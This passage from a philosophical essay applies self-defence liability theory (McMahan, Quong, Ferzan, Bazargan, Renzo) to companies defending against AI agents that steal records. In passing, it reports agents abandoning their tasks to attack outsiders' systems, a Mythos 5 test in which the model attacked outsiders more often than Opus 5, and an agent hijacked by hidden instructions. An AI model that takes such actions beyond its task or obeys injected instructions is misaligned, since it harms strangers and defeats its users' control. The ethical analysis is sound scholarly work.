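On Quong's account, the careful firm's liability depends partly on whether running capable agents is a justified practice, as careful driving is, and the firm does not control that. Quong thinks driving qualifies because each careful journey carries a very low risk, any harm is a side effect, and the risks do not fall disproportionately on particular groups. Even people without cars benefit from buses, deliveries and an economy that depends on roads. By contrast, he thinks keeping a tiger, an abnormally risky activity, might be permissible only where there is a fair way to share the costs, such as a tax-funded scheme to compensate victims.

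An agent that can only read its owner's calendar is more like a car than a tiger. Agents with passwords and open internet access are harder to classify. The careful firm has no use for customer records, so for the firm the theft is a side effect, even if the agent takes the records as a means of finishing its task. The distribution of benefits is less favourable, because a business that runs no agents can still lose its data to one and may gain little in return beyond cheaper services from firms that run them.

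The most useful evidence would be the rate at which agents harm strangers when their operators take proper precautions, and how severe that harm is. Lists of incidents cannot provide this rate because they leave out harmless runs. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 cannot provide it either, and shows little about careful operators, because the usual safeguards were off. Evidence about whether precautions lower the rate much, who suffers the remaining harm, and whether those people receive compensation would also matter.

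A single rate for all agents could be misleading. In Järviniemi and colleagues' exercises, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders far more often than Opus 5 did. A firm that chose Mythos 5 could not defend itself by citing an average that included Opus 5.

Another difficulty is that Quong measures the risk of driving journey by journey but counts the benefits of driving in general, including ambulances and food deliveries. He judges the risk this way because nobody may drive on black ice just because driving is usually safe. Applied to agents, this approach would let a firm that collects market prices justify its risks by pointing to other people's medical research. More plausibly, each run has to be worth the risk it imposes. The careful firm might still pass that test if the risk was small enough.

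Without better evidence, the comparison with driving is only a weak reason to think that a careful firm is not liable. If running such agents is not a justified practice, strangers may have a right that firms not run them, and on Quong's account the firm could be liable despite its precautions. Ferzan would still regard the firm as blameless, provided it had good reason to think it was acting permissibly.

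### Whether blame changes how much harm is proportionate

Even a liable operator is liable only to a certain amount of harm. McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, argues that this amount depends partly on how culpable the attacker is and partly on how serious the threat is. He was replying to an earlier version of Ferzan's account. He describes it as the view that once an attacker is culpable, the defender's beliefs determine whether the defence is necessary and proportionate, even if those beliefs are unreasonable. This view has some appeal because the harm from the defender's mistakes falls on the attacker, who created the emergency.

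McMahan's counterexample is a woman in a bad mood who is about to give a man a sharp pinch. He mistakes this for a deadly attack, fails to notice that he could walk away, and hits her harder than he meant to, killing her. The view McMahan is criticising implies that the killing is justified, which is very hard to believe. It would also let a company wipe the careless firm's servers because the company had unreasonably mistaken a minor intrusion for sabotage, and it would give the company no moral reason to check first.

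Quong agrees that there is an upper limit on defensive harm but denies that it varies with blame. He compares two violent muggers, Dave, who has no excuse, and Eric, who is acting under mild coercion. In a second pair, Gary threatens to assault a man in a bar while sober, and Frank threatens the same assault while mildly drunk on drinks from his friends that he thought were non-alcoholic. Quong finds it counterintuitive that a victim may use more force against Dave than against Eric, or against Gary than against Frank. He concludes that the limit depends on what he calls the stringency of the threatened right, meaning how important it is.

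The thief and the careless firm threaten the same records. On McMahan's view, the company might be allowed to lock the thief's server but only to halt the firm's agent. Quong would set the same limit on the company's defence in both cases. His examples support this only modestly, because the parties in them differ much less in blame than a thief and a careless firm do. People may also feel that the thief deserves worse treatment, but that is a reason to punish him and doesn't show that the company may do more to defend itself.

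McMahan's own example of slight blame is not decisive either. A woman tries to shoot a man she believes is about to commit murder, though a more careful look would have shown that he was an actor rehearsing a play. Her gun is unloaded, but the man has no way of knowing this. McMahan still doubts that he would be justified in killing her. But killing her would save nobody, which may explain the doubt better than the fact that she is only slightly to blame.

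A defender of McMahan could argue that people have a weightier right against deliberate theft than against accidental loss. The attacker's state of mind would then affect the limit by changing the weight of the threatened right. Quong resists this because he thinks rights are claims about how others behave, which people can in principle check, and not about what others intend. Christie replies that an attacker's evidence can be as hard to discover as his intentions. The company can see which records the agent is copying, but not whether the operator received a warning and ignored it.

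## The view that sending out a risky agent is enough

The careful firm is not liable on Ferzan's account, and perhaps not on Quong's. Avoiding liability is much harder on McMahan and Otsuka's view. They hold that people can become liable by knowingly risking other people's safety, even when the risk was reasonable and they took every precaution. If they are right, a firm that sends out an agent, knowing that agents occasionally attack strangers, has little ground to complain when a stranger halts the agent.

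### The driver and the phone

The best-known example is the conscientious driver in McMahan's *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005). A man keeps his car in good repair and always drives carefully, but a freak event sends it out of control towards a pedestrian. The car will kill her unless she blows it up with him inside.

McMahan thinks the woman may kill the driver in self-defence without wronging him. The driver set "a couple of tons of steel" rolling for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk of killing someone. He had no way of knowing that this journey would endanger her, but she has done nothing to lose her right to life, and nothing justifies killing her. The harm cannot be split between them, so one of them must die. It is fairer that he should, because he exposed her to a risk and she did nothing comparable to him.

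Philosophers call someone in the driver's position a minimally responsible threat, because he bears some responsibility for the danger but is not to blame for it. McMahan admits that the difference between the driver and the pedestrian is slight. The pedestrian could also have prevented the accident by staying at home, so McMahan's argument depends on who imposed the risk rather than who could have avoided it.

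The nearest legal parallel is strict liability, under which people who do certain dangerous things must pay for the damage even if they were not at fault. The law does not usually apply strict liability to driving, so a careful driver who injured a pedestrian would not owe her damages. McMahan thinks justice favours making him pay, though lawmakers must also consider the wider effects of such a rule.

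McMahan contrasts the driver with a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. The caller acts freely, and his call will kill someone as directly as the car will. But phone calls do not normally endanger anyone, and he has no reason to suspect that this one will. McMahan therefore holds people responsible for a threat only if they were doing something that people know or can see is risky for others, or if they should have noticed a real risk in the circumstances.

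Like the driver, the careful firm knowingly exposes strangers to a small risk for its own purposes. Its precautions free it from blame and, since McMahan thinks liability comes in degrees, reduce the harm that the company may do to it. But the firm is still partly liable.

A worthier purpose would not remove the sender's liability either. McMahan considers exempting an ambulance driver on the way to an accident, but he can't find a principled place to stop. The exemption might also have to cover a parent taking a child to the doctor, someone taking a sick dog to the vet, or a philosopher driving to a talk on self-defence. By the same reasoning, a hospital would be liable if its agent attacked a stranger, unless the attack were justified.

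### How foreseeable the misconduct has to be

The driver and the caller may differ less than McMahan suggests. Someone could have wired the phone to a bomb, but that is much less likely than a car accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that a small difference in probability then decides whether a person keeps the right to life.

Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, turns this worry into a dilemma. She compares the driver with a man who does harm by flipping a light switch, as in Quong's example. If "foreseeable" harm means harm that would surprise nobody, neither the man nor the driver could foresee the harm they do. If it means any harm that someone could imagine, both could.

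A numerical threshold for risk would not help much. Burri imagines a rule that an activity counts as risky if an hour of it has more than a one in a million chance of seriously harming someone. An experienced owner of a gentle dog could not tell whether walking it counts as risky under this rule. The answer might also depend on whether she compared herself with similar owners over one year or over a decade, and neither comparison is uniquely correct.

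Firms that run agents have the same difficulty. To estimate an agent's risk, a firm might look at all agents, at agents built on the same model, or only at well-supervised agents that collect prices. In *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* (2022), Burri argues that judgements about permissible risk should rely less on numerical estimates of individual risk. Conscientious people can usually think of factors they cannot measure that might make their conduct more dangerous.

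Burri's own test is whether an activity is permissible only if people take certain precautions. Drivers, for example, have to train and slow down in bad weather, whereas nobody needs training to switch on a light. The harm must also come from a danger that the precautions are meant to prevent. Burri therefore does not hold a driver responsible if the noise of the passing car gives someone with a heart condition a heart attack.

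On this test, running an agent with passwords and open internet access is a risky activity. A firm should restrict what such an agent can reach and monitor what it does, partly to stop it from breaking into other people's systems. A break-in is therefore the kind of harm the firm is responsible for. If the agent's ordinary price request instead triggered an unknown bug that shut down a shop's heating, the firm would be more like the driver who startled the heart patient.

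Published incidents matter because people can't have a duty to guard against a danger that nobody has reason to suspect. Burri gives the example of bad breath. If it caused lung cancer and nobody had discovered this, we would not hold people responsible for the harm they caused by talking. Before anyone had reported an agent abandoning its task to attack an outsider, a firm could have compared itself to the caller. That comparison is much less convincing after the intrusion at Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5. The attacks by hackers using Claude Code are weaker evidence of this danger, because the hackers wanted those attacks.

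A firm could object that the two incidents came from tests of hacking ability, and that an ordinary agent that collects prices may be far less dangerous. This is a good reason to think that the risk is small, but McMahan's driver also imposes a very small risk. Missing the news would not excuse a firm either, since the risk only has to be foreseeable. The incidents have moved operators of agents with broad access from the caller's position towards the driver's, though someone whose agent can only read her calendar is still close to the caller.

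### Whether a reasonable gamble can cost someone a right

Many philosophers think the driver has done too little to lose his right to life. Seth Lazar argues that taking a slight risk and then having bizarre luck is not important enough to override the strong moral rule against killing. The worry is greater when someone's evidence indicates that she must act, as when a mother attacks an innocent man who looks exactly like a known child-killer, because she has no real choice about taking the risk. Few firms are under that kind of pressure to send out an agent to collect market prices.

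McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, accepts that the driver's fate is out of all proportion to his responsibility, but replies that liability differs from desert. What people deserve depends only on what they have done, whereas liability arises when someone must suffer a harm and we have to decide who. If nothing else distinguishes two people, even a slight difference in responsibility can make the more responsible one liable.

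Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, takes a position between the two. He thinks minimally responsible people are liable to some harm but not to death, because the harm must match their responsibility. On his formula, someone who bears n per cent of the responsibility for a wrongful harm is liable to at most n per cent of that harm. The pedestrian may still kill the driver, but only because killing someone already liable to serious harm is a lesser evil than letting him kill someone liable to none.

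Suppose the careful firm's agent threatens to cost the company $200,000, and the firm bears 10 per cent of the responsibility. On Bazargan's formula, the firm is liable to lose up to $20,000. If halting the run costs the firm $3,000, the company owes it nothing. If the company wiped a server worth $50,000, it would need a lesser-evil justification for the other $30,000, and the firm could claim compensation for that part. Nobody can measure responsibility this precisely, but the example shows why Lazar's objection is much weaker when the harm is a halted program. Slight responsibility may be enough to make a firm liable to lose an afternoon's computing, even if it is too little to make a person liable to be killed.

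The worry about small differences in foreseeability also becomes less serious, because it is less disturbing for such a difference to determine who pays for a failed run than who lives and who dies.

Bazargan also answers critics who think it unfair to hold people liable when they acted as morality required. An injured walker breaks into an empty cabin for bandages and a phone. The walker acts rightly but still owes the owner for the window and the supplies, because making the owner pay would be more unfair. A person can therefore be liable to a loss without having done anything blameworthy.

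Ferzan could accept that the walker must pay and still deny that anyone may use defensive force against a blameless person. Steel's *Defensive and Remedial Liability* (2023) shows that these are separate questions. Bazargan suggests that defence may seem to require blame because it usually involves violence, while compensation usually involves money, but he rejects this as a reason to require blame. Even those who accept it have less reason to require blame when halting an agent costs its operator only money.

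There is still a reason to prefer compensation where it would work. Bazargan cites David Rodin's point that defenders usually have an interest in the outcome, little time and incomplete information, whereas a court can examine the facts afterwards. If an agent is only slowing down the company's website, the company could reasonably put up with the delay and bill the firm. But compensation can't restore customers' privacy once someone has published their records.

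Critics of McMahan also point out that the pedestrian took a risk. She knew that cars sometimes leave the road, so perhaps she and the driver should toss a coin. Bazargan changes the example to a poor village where cars rarely appear. The driver is much more likely to hit somebody than any particular villager is to be hit, so a villager who goes for a walk has hardly gambled.

The company is less innocent than the villager, since it left a leaked password working on a server connected to the internet. But this endangered the company and its customers, not the firm. Bazargan similarly distinguishes gambling with one's own life from gambling with someone else's. The company's carelessness might still affect how it and the firm should share the losses, which is easier when the losses are financial than when someone dies.

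The problem is harder if the company runs similar agents itself. McMahan discusses a driver whose car goes out of control and threatens another driver. Both took the same risk by driving, but he expects most people to agree that only the one who now threatens the other is liable. Burri finds this hard to reconcile with McMahan's appeal to fairness. In a society where everyone drives equally often, the two drivers have made the same choices and differ only in luck. Even if most people would agree with McMahan, his appeal to fairness does not explain why only one driver is liable.

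Burri also imagines a driver who finds walking painful and would gladly give up driving if she had a decent alternative. It seems unfair to make her bear all the harm from a risk that a healthy pedestrian never needed to take. Burri concludes that responsibility can justify making risk-takers bear the harm only if people have equal opportunities and reasonable alternatives, know in advance that they will bear it, and differ in the risks they impose on one another. There must also be some independent reason for making risk-takers bear the harm. Since these conditions rarely hold, she thinks culpability is a better basis for liability.

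Halting a program is less serious than killing a person, but that difference does little to answer Burri's argument. If the firm's choice to send out the agent gives no reason to make the firm bear the harm, it gives none when the harm is small. A small business that could not survive without an agent might resemble the disabled driver in her example.

Helen Frowe, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among those who base liability on fairness, offers a better defence of this view. She distinguishes a right that others not take a risk from a right that they not make you bear any resulting losses. The company can reasonably demand that the careful firm not leave strangers with the losses, though not that it stop running agents.

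Burri would reply that a fair society could let pedestrians bear some of the harm from driving, as long as everyone knew the rules and had good alternatives. Businesses have no such understanding about agents. A separate reason to place the cost on operators is that they decide how many agents to run and how much to spend on supervising them. If the firm pays for the intrusions, it has a reason to run fewer agents or supervise them better. This supports making the firm bear modest losses, though the argument is as much about incentives as about responsibility.

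### Developers and tool suppliers

The operator is rarely the only party that contributed to an attack. The developer contributed too, and other companies may have supplied the browser, the hosting or the software that lets the agent log in to websites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case with the same problem, which it calls Arrows, about an archer with poisoned arrows. One woman makes the arrows, another poisons them, and the victim can save herself only by shooting one of the two.

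The view that only the archer is liable is hard to accept here, since the women seem as bad as he is. An exception for people working together would cover a developer who builds a model for a gang of thieves, but not the developer of a general-purpose model that a thief happens to rent.

Supporters of the more moderate view, which sets stricter conditions for indirect contributors, compare two threats. In one, a gunman will kill you unless you shoot an innocent person. In the other, he will kill you unless you give him the code to a safe containing his gun, which he will then use to kill an innocent person. Many people think giving him the code is easier to justify than shooting. Similarly, a model's benefits might justify a developer's releasing it even though some customers will use it to steal, while the same benefits would not justify the developer's stealing. If the release is justified,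 and justified conduct does not make people liable, the developer is not liable for the thefts.

McMahan does not think distance from the harm is decisive. In one of his examples, an official writes dishonest legal arguments that allow interrogators to torture an innocent suspect. McMahan thinks the suspect may harm the official if that would prevent the torture, even though someone else will carry it out. A murderer's mother, by contrast, is not liable merely for having a child. Her choice did not shape the murder as the official's arguments shaped the torture.

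A developer usually resembles the official more than the mother, because training affects how an agent responds to obstacles. Customers did not cause the large gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in the simulated exercises described earlier. A developer that knew of such results and hid them from the careful firm would bear more responsibility for the intrusion than the firm would.

The supplier of an ordinary web browser contributes much less. McMahan similarly argues that taxpayers who fund an unjust war are not usually liable to attack, because each contributes very little and harming one of them would not reduce the threat. But in another of the encyclopedia's cases, a man drowns his victim in a bath with the help of 110 people, who each pour in a litre of water for a share of a $20 reward. The victim may plausibly kill one of them to escape, even though each contributes little and 100 litres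 would have been enough. These helpers knew what the water was for, however, whereas the browser company does not know that it is helping with a theft.

McMahan argues that when a harm cannot be divided, it can be fair for the most responsible person to bear all of it. If the developer hid the test results, this suggests that the developer should bear the harm instead of the careful firm. The company under attack often cannot arrange this during the attack. Halting the run costs the firm money, while shutting down the developer's servers would also cut off thousands of uninvolved customers.

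The company can still defend itself against the firm, which is more responsible for the attack than the company is. The firm can then recover its losses from the developer, whereas a dead driver cannot pass his loss on to the manufacturer of a faulty car. McMahan's rule about indivisible harms therefore matters less for agents than for drivers, provided that someone can identify the developer and make it pay.

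### The thief, the careless firm and the careful firm

On the responsibility account, the company may do more to the thief than to anyone else. It may block his agent, halt or redirect its run, or waste his money. It may also enter his machines if no milder defence would work and the harm to him is proportionate to the threat. He has no claim to compensation, and the company need not accept any loss to spare him.

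The careless firm is also liable, and because it was reckless, the company may do more to it. Halting or redirecting its agent is easy to justify, even if this ruins several days of work. The company might also be justified in entering the firm's server to stop the agent if the records were very sensitive and nothing else would work. Destroying the firm's unrelated files would be much harder to defend.

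The company may halt the careful firm's agent too, but it might have to bear some of the harm itself. McMahan imagines a minimally responsible person who will paralyse you unless you paralyse him. McMahan thinks you should accept losing a finger if that would leave the person the use of his arms. You would not have to do this for someone who was fully to blame. Likewise, if the company could stop the theft by taking its server offline for ten minutes, it should probably do that rather than destroy a month of the careful firm's work.

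When the company cannot share the harm during the attack, McMahan thinks it has a reason to compensate the firm for part of it afterwards, because sharing would have been fairer had it been possible. He thinks this even though the firm was liable to the harm, which conflicts with the usual view that liable people have no claim to compensation for such harm.

These unmet shares can also add up. McMahan suggests that this may explain why killing many attackers is harder to justify when they are only minimally responsible. A faulty update to a popular model could send the agents of a thousand careful firms to the company's server. Each firm might be liable to have its agent's run halted if that agent had come alone, but the company might have to accept more disruption before destroying all their work.

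## Hijacked agents, borrowed machines and other innocent parties

The careful firm at least chose to send an agent onto other companies' websites. The user of a hijacked agent had only asked it to sort her email and pay her bills before an outsider's hidden instructions took it over. Some bystanders have even less to do with an attack, such as a hospital whose server happens to carry the thief's traffic. If such users and bystanders have kept all their rights, a company that harms them in self-defence needs a justification that does not depend on anything they did.

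### The falling woman and other innocent people

The example of a woman blown down a well by the wind comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The accounts of liability disagree about her because Thomson looks at what will happen to the man at the bottom, while Otsuka, McMahan, Ferzan and Quong ask whether she has done anything. Ferzan holds that she is not culpable, because she is not acting at all. Quong holds that she also keeps her rights, because in falling she does not treat anyone as if they lacked rights.

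On another view, the woman is liable to some harm whether or not she violates anyone's rights. Some philosophers, including Victor Tadros, think people are liable to any harm they have a duty to bear, however that duty arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with taxes, which people must pay even though they have done nothing to forfeit their income. Bazargan applies the view to an unconscious man whom a tornado flings at another person. If the man could prevent his body from injuring that person, he would have a duty to do so even if he had to bear some harm, so he can be liable to some defensive force.

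This view fits the hijacked user's case well. If she learned what her agent was doing, she would be obliged to switch it off, even if that meant paying a bill late, so the company hardly wrongs her by doing it for her. But she would not be obliged to destroy her laptop to protect a stranger's customer records, so this argument would not justify the company in destroying it.

Her case also differs from the falling woman's because the threat comes from her property, not her body. Few people think a man must let a stranger's empty caravan run him over rather than damage it.

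The falling woman is an innocent threat. An innocent obstructor blocks the victim's escape without endangering anyone, like someone stuck in the doorway of a burning building. Suppose the company shares a rented account service with another firm. The company cannot cancel the leaked password until the other firm's overnight backup finishes, and stopping the backup would ruin it. The other firm is an innocent obstructor because its backup is in the way but it has not threatened anyone.

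An innocent shield is someone an attacker hides behind. If the thief sends his traffic through a hospital's server, the company might be able to stop him only by knocking that server offline, which could interrupt patients' care. But the server also passes the attack on, so the hospital is not purely a shield. It is mainly a shield if the thief could just as easily have used any other machine, and more like the falling woman if he got in because the company trusts connections from the hospital. Modal's customer was in a similar position during the Hugging Face intrusion. American bills on hacking back have treated intermediary machines as a separate category.

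Bystanders neither threaten the victim nor stand in the way. For example, two hundred small shops might rent space on the same server as the thief, and they would all go offline if the company shut the server down.

Many people think it is easier to justify harming an innocent threat than harming a bystander. In *On Permissible Killing*, an interview with 3:16 AM, the philosopher Alec Walen explains this by saying that innocent threats own some extra bad luck. Their claims are weaker because, unlike the shops, they are about to make someone else worse off. But the wind was bad luck for both the woman and the man beneath her, so it is not obvious why the bad luck belongs to her. It is easier to say that it belongs to the hijacked user, because she owns the agent and benefits when it works. Otsuka, who sees no moral difference between innocent threats and bystanders, would give her the same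 protection as the shops.

### What manipulation changes

An outsider's deception might give the hijacked user more protection than an honest mistake would. *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of manipulation. Soldiers who hide behind civilians change the enemy's circumstances, giving the enemy a new reason not to shoot. People who brainwash child soldiers change the children's values. A deceiver changes neither circumstances nor values, but misleads the victim about what she has reason to do. A thief who deliberately routes his attack through a hospital manipulates the company by changing its circumstances, but Renzo's argument concerns deception.

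In Renzo's main example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Bianca believes it and attacks Clint. In a second version, odd lighting creates an illusion and nobody deceives her. In a third, Al persuades her in good faith but is mistaken. Bianca has equally good evidence and takes equal care each time, so it is hard to see why her liability should vary.

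Renzo grants that Bianca is equally responsible in all three cases but argues that she is less liable in the first. Another possible answer is that Al has taken over her agency, so that the attack is really his. Renzo does not rely on this, because he finds an argument by the philosopher Sarah Buss persuasive. Bianca still considered her evidence and made a decision, as she did when the lighting misled her.

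His reason is that Al has wronged Bianca as well as Clint. By tricking her into attacking an innocent man, Al exposed her to Clint's self-defence, so he owes it to her to bear the harm himself. If Clint could save himself by killing either of them, he would wrong Bianca by killing her instead of Al. If Clint knew nothing of the plot and attacked Bianca, she would be permitted to divert the harm to Al or even use him as a shield.

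Renzo's Pre-emption Principle applies when a manipulator culpably or recklessly acts to mislead someone about what she has reason to do, and she acts on the false appearance. The manipulator, not the person misled, is then liable to bear at least some of the harm resulting from her action. But the principle applies only if imposing that harm on the manipulator would achieve its purpose. If killing Al would not save Clint, Bianca is as liable as she would be after an honest mistake.

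Operators can be in Bianca's position. Suppose a con man uses forged papers to convince an operator that she has bought the company's old customer records. He also sends her the leaked password, and she sends her agent to collect the records. A second operator makes the same mistake because a software fault shows her the wrong address, and a third because a clerk honestly confuses two companies. On Renzo's view, all three operators are equally responsible. But if the company could stop the copying by disabling the con man's account or halting the first operator's agent, it should disable his account. In the other two cases, there is nobody else to bear the harm in the operator's place.

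The hijacked user's case is different because the hidden text deceived her agent, not her. If the agent is only a tool, it has no liability to lose. The user did not decide to do anything to the company. But Renzo's reasoning seems to apply to her at least as strongly as to Bianca, because the outsider wronged her by taking over her agent and exposed her to the company's defence.

In practice, the company can rarely make the hijacker bear the harm in time, because it probably does not know who he is, and harming him would not stop an agent that already has its instructions. The user is then as liable as she would have been if a software fault had sent her agent astray. She is not liable at all on Ferzan's account, but on McMahan's she might be slightly liable for knowingly running an agent that could go wrong.

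Manipulation therefore matters less during the attack than afterwards. Renzo thinks a manipulator can also owe a remedy later. For example, someone who tricks another person into buying a needlessly expensive insurance policy must repay the extra cost. If the police find the outsider, he owes the user whatever she lost when the company halted her agent. After a pure accident, perhaps nobody owes her this.

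Renzo argues that people's claims against one another can affect whom it is fair to harm, so the outsider's debt to the user could affect what the company may do to her. A simpler explanation of why it is fairer to harm Al than Bianca is that Al is more responsible, or more to blame, for the danger to Clint. To separate the two explanations, Renzo supposes that Al sincerely but wrongly believes Clint has a bomb, and makes sure Bianca acts by lying to her that the explosion would kill someone she loves. Al and Bianca might then be equally responsible for the danger, but Renzo thinks it could still be fairer to harm Al. He admits that some readers will disagree. The hijacked user's case does not depend on which explanation is right, because the outsider has wronged her and is also far more to blame than she is.

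Being manipulated protects people from liability only for actions that the false appearance would have justified if it were true. In another of Renzo's cases, Al persuades Bianca that she must push Clint to stop him from spilling coffee on her dress. She throws a heavy object at him instead. Bianca is liable for most of the harm, because even a real threat to her dress would not have justified throwing the object. Similarly, suppose a con man persuades an operator that a rival has copied her photographs, and she sends an agent to delete the rival's entire website. She could not shift all the blame to the con man, because deleting the site would have been excessive even if the rival had copied her photographs.

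A victim of manipulation can also be partly liable if he carelessly exposed himself to it. Renzo assumes that the victims in his cases did not do so culpably, recklessly or negligently, but adds in a note that someone who did might remain partly liable. Philosophers call this idea tracing. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink.

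Suppose the user gave her email agent all her passwords and let it browse any website, despite a clear warning about hidden instructions. Her responsibility for the attack would then stem from that decision. She would still seem less responsible than the careless firm, which had warnings that its own agent was already trying passwords on other companies' sites. If the hidden text would also have defeated the recommended settings, her carelessness made no difference to the attack, and there is less reason to blame her for it. A user who kept those settings bears little responsibility, since she could reasonably rely on the developer to choose them well.

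Renzo's principle does not cover people who mislead others by accident. Al might make a joke about Clint's bomb that Bianca understands but a stranger overhears and believes. Similarly, a security researcher might publish an example of a hostile instruction without considering that an agent could read the page and obey it. Renzo is inclined to extend the principle to people who are reckless in this way, but says this would need further argument.

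### A permission to favour oneself

Even if the hijacked user is not liable, the company might claim that it may put its own interests first. Most people accept this about rescues: nobody has to lose a leg to save a stranger. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, critics of this permission argued that if people may give their own interests extra weight when they refuse to help, it is hard to see why they may not do so when they harm someone. The critics meant this as an objection, but several writers on self-defence have accepted the conclusion.

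Quong is one of them. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Council, he described a case like the falling woman's as a tragedy in which neither party has done anything wrong. He thinks the person at the bottom may infringe the falling person's rights, because people are permitted to favour themselves. That permission is personal, so a stranger watching from the top of the well could not use it.

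The main objection is that this permits too much. If a man may kill an innocent woman to save himself, why may he not eat a baby to avoid starving, or trample someone blocking a fire exit? Quong agrees that the permission needs limits, and says it would be wrong to grab a passer-by and use his body as a shield.

Quong's limit is that nobody may use another person merely as a means, which he reads broadly to include using the space a person occupies. The limit permits killing the falling woman because the man gets nothing from her that he would have lacked if she had never been there. It forbids trampling the person at the exit because the escape route runs through her space. This is the result Quong wants, but critics doubt that taking someone's space amounts to using the person.

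The test would treat halting an agent differently from redirecting it. If the company halts the hijacked user's agent, the company ends up roughly where it would have been if she had never owned one. If it makes the agent report the outsider's instructions or waste the outsider's time, it uses her property at her expense. Similarly, the company could block traffic from the hospital's server, but it could not use the server as a route to the thief. It also could not remove the other firm's backup if that firm is entitled to the space the backup occupies.

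A company might not have this permission. The man in the well may favour himself because his own life is at stake, and a company has no life to lose. Its customers may have a personal stake in keeping their records private, but it is the company that is defending those records. Seth Lazar's version may fit better. He thinks that special duties to particular people change what counts as the lesser evil when we defend them. A company that has promised to protect its customers' records owes those customers more than it owes strangers, although a contract is a weaker tie than friendship or parenthood.

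### Choosing the lesser evil and paying for it

A company or a hired security firm can appeal to the lesser evil without any personal permission, but the standard is stricter. McMahan holds in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that harm to a bystander must be substantially less than the harm it prevents. In *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, he discusses bombers whose mission threatens innocent villagers but would save about 17 innocent people for every one it killed. This seems proportionate to him, even though killing is worse than letting die. In the trolley case the ratio is only five to one, and most people still think turning the trolley is permissible.

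No agreed ratio exists for comparing stolen records with lost working hours, but defenders rarely need one when a user's agent has been hijacked, because the two harms are usually far apart in size. For example, halting the agent might cost its user a $40 late fee, while letting it continue might expose the bank details of 50,000 people.

The number of people harmed matters more when they are innocent. A common approach compares the threat with the harm to each liable attacker separately, but a company defending itself must add up the losses of innocent people. If an outsider hijacked 10,000 agents, halting them might cost their owners a total of $400,000 in late fees, and the company could not impose that loss to save itself $100,000.

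Since harm to a liable person counts for less, the company should destroy the thief's files rather than take two hundred shops offline, even if the shops would lose less than he would. It should almost never disable the hospital's server to protect ordinary commercial records, because patients could die.

Using an innocent person can sometimes be justified as the lesser evil, although Quong's limit seems to forbid it. Bazargan imagines someone who can survive a thrown spear only by grabbing your arm as a shield, which will leave you with shallow cuts. He thinks you have a duty to allow this, and that the person owes you compensation if the attacker has escaped. By the same reasoning, the company might be justified in making the hijacked agent reveal the outsider's instructions if this cost its owner only a few cents of computing. This would be harder to justify if the agent might also reveal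 the contents of her email.

Courts have developed a similar doctrine for property, called private necessity, which allows people to use or damage someone else's property to prevent a much greater harm to themselves. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, decided in Vermont in 1908, a storm caught a family sailing on Lake Champlain, and they tied their boat to a private dock. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm drove the boat ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. The court held that necessity could justify tying up at the dock and that the family could sue the owner for casting them off.

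*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, decided in Minnesota in 1910, was about who should pay for damage to a dock. A steamship had finished unloading in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept it tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore out, and the waves threw the ship against the dock. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but upheld an award of $500 to the dock's owners. It said the owners could not have recovered anything if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, but the crew had deliberately kept the ship there to save it, and this had damaged the dock.

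Together, the cases suggest that innocent owners may have to tolerate an emergency use of their property but should not have to pay for it. Bazargan explains how both can apply to the cabin owner in his example. The owner must let the injured walker in because keeping him out would save a little property but leave him to die. Paying the owner back later costs the walker only money, so it does not defeat the purpose of breaking in.

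On this reasoning, the company may halt the hijacked user's agent but owes her the $40. The distinction in *Vincent* also helps with the shared server. The company owes the other customers nothing if the thief's activity crashes the server, but if it deliberately shuts the server down to save its own records, it should pay the shops for the sales they lose.

These cases support interfering with a hijacked agent, because the agent poses a threat and the docks did not. But the family on Lake Champlain were in danger of drowning, and neither boat's crew had to break into anything, so the cases give much less support to a company that enters a stranger's computer to protect commercial records.

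The answer about the $40 is different on the view that people are liable to harms they have a duty to bear. If the user had a duty to switch off her agent even if that meant a late fee, the company does not wrong her by making her bear the fee and owes her nothing for it. It would owe her compensation only for losses beyond what she had a duty to accept. On either view, the outsider should pay in the end, but where compensation is due, it seems unfair to make the user wait until someone finds him.

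According to one argument, first made about harm to civilians in war, defenders who harm innocent people and do not compensate them make their original act unjust in retrospect. Compensation would have reduced the harm, usually without making the defence less effective, so the defenders did not choose the least harmful option. If this is right, a company that interferes with innocent people's machines should be ready to pay them.

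### Whether an innocent operator may fight back

Suppose the company tries to enter the hijacked user's laptop to stop the agent, and her security software detects an intruder. Whether she may keep the company out depends on a disputed question about the trolley case. A workman on the side track sees that someone is about to turn the trolley towards him. The dispute is over whether he may destroy the switch with a grenade, which would kill the person at the switch and leave the five people on the main track to die.

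Some philosophers, including Uwe Steinhoff, think the person at the switch is liable because she threatens a man who has kept his rights, even though she is justified. On their view, the workman may therefore throw the grenade. McMahan, Quong and Frowe all think her justification means that she is not liable, but they disagree about what the workman may do. Quong would let him kill her to save himself, at least if this did not prevent the rescue of the five. McMahan would not, but he would let the workman jam the switch by remote control, even though the five would then die. Frowe would not allow even that, because she thinks the person at the switch is usually required to save the five, and that morality cannot both require the rescue and permit someone to prevent it.

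McMahan's position suggests that the user's software might be allowed to shut the company out by closing the connection, but not to damage the company's network in return. On Frowe's view, the software should do neither if the company is preventing a much greater harm. If the company can appeal only to a permission to favour itself, the user has the same permission and may resist.

But unlike the workman, who could lose his life, the user may lose only a late fee. Like the cabin's owner, she should accept a small loss that prevents a much larger one. She would have more reason to resist if the company were about to erase the only copies of her family photographs.

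Unlike the workman, she can also usually end the danger herself, by switching off her agent once someone tells her what it is doing. If she then keeps the company out and lets the agent continue, she becomes responsible for the theft. Before she knows, nobody could reasonably blame her for keeping the company out, because her software cannot distinguish it from a burglar. If the company can contact her in time, it should warn her before it breaks in.

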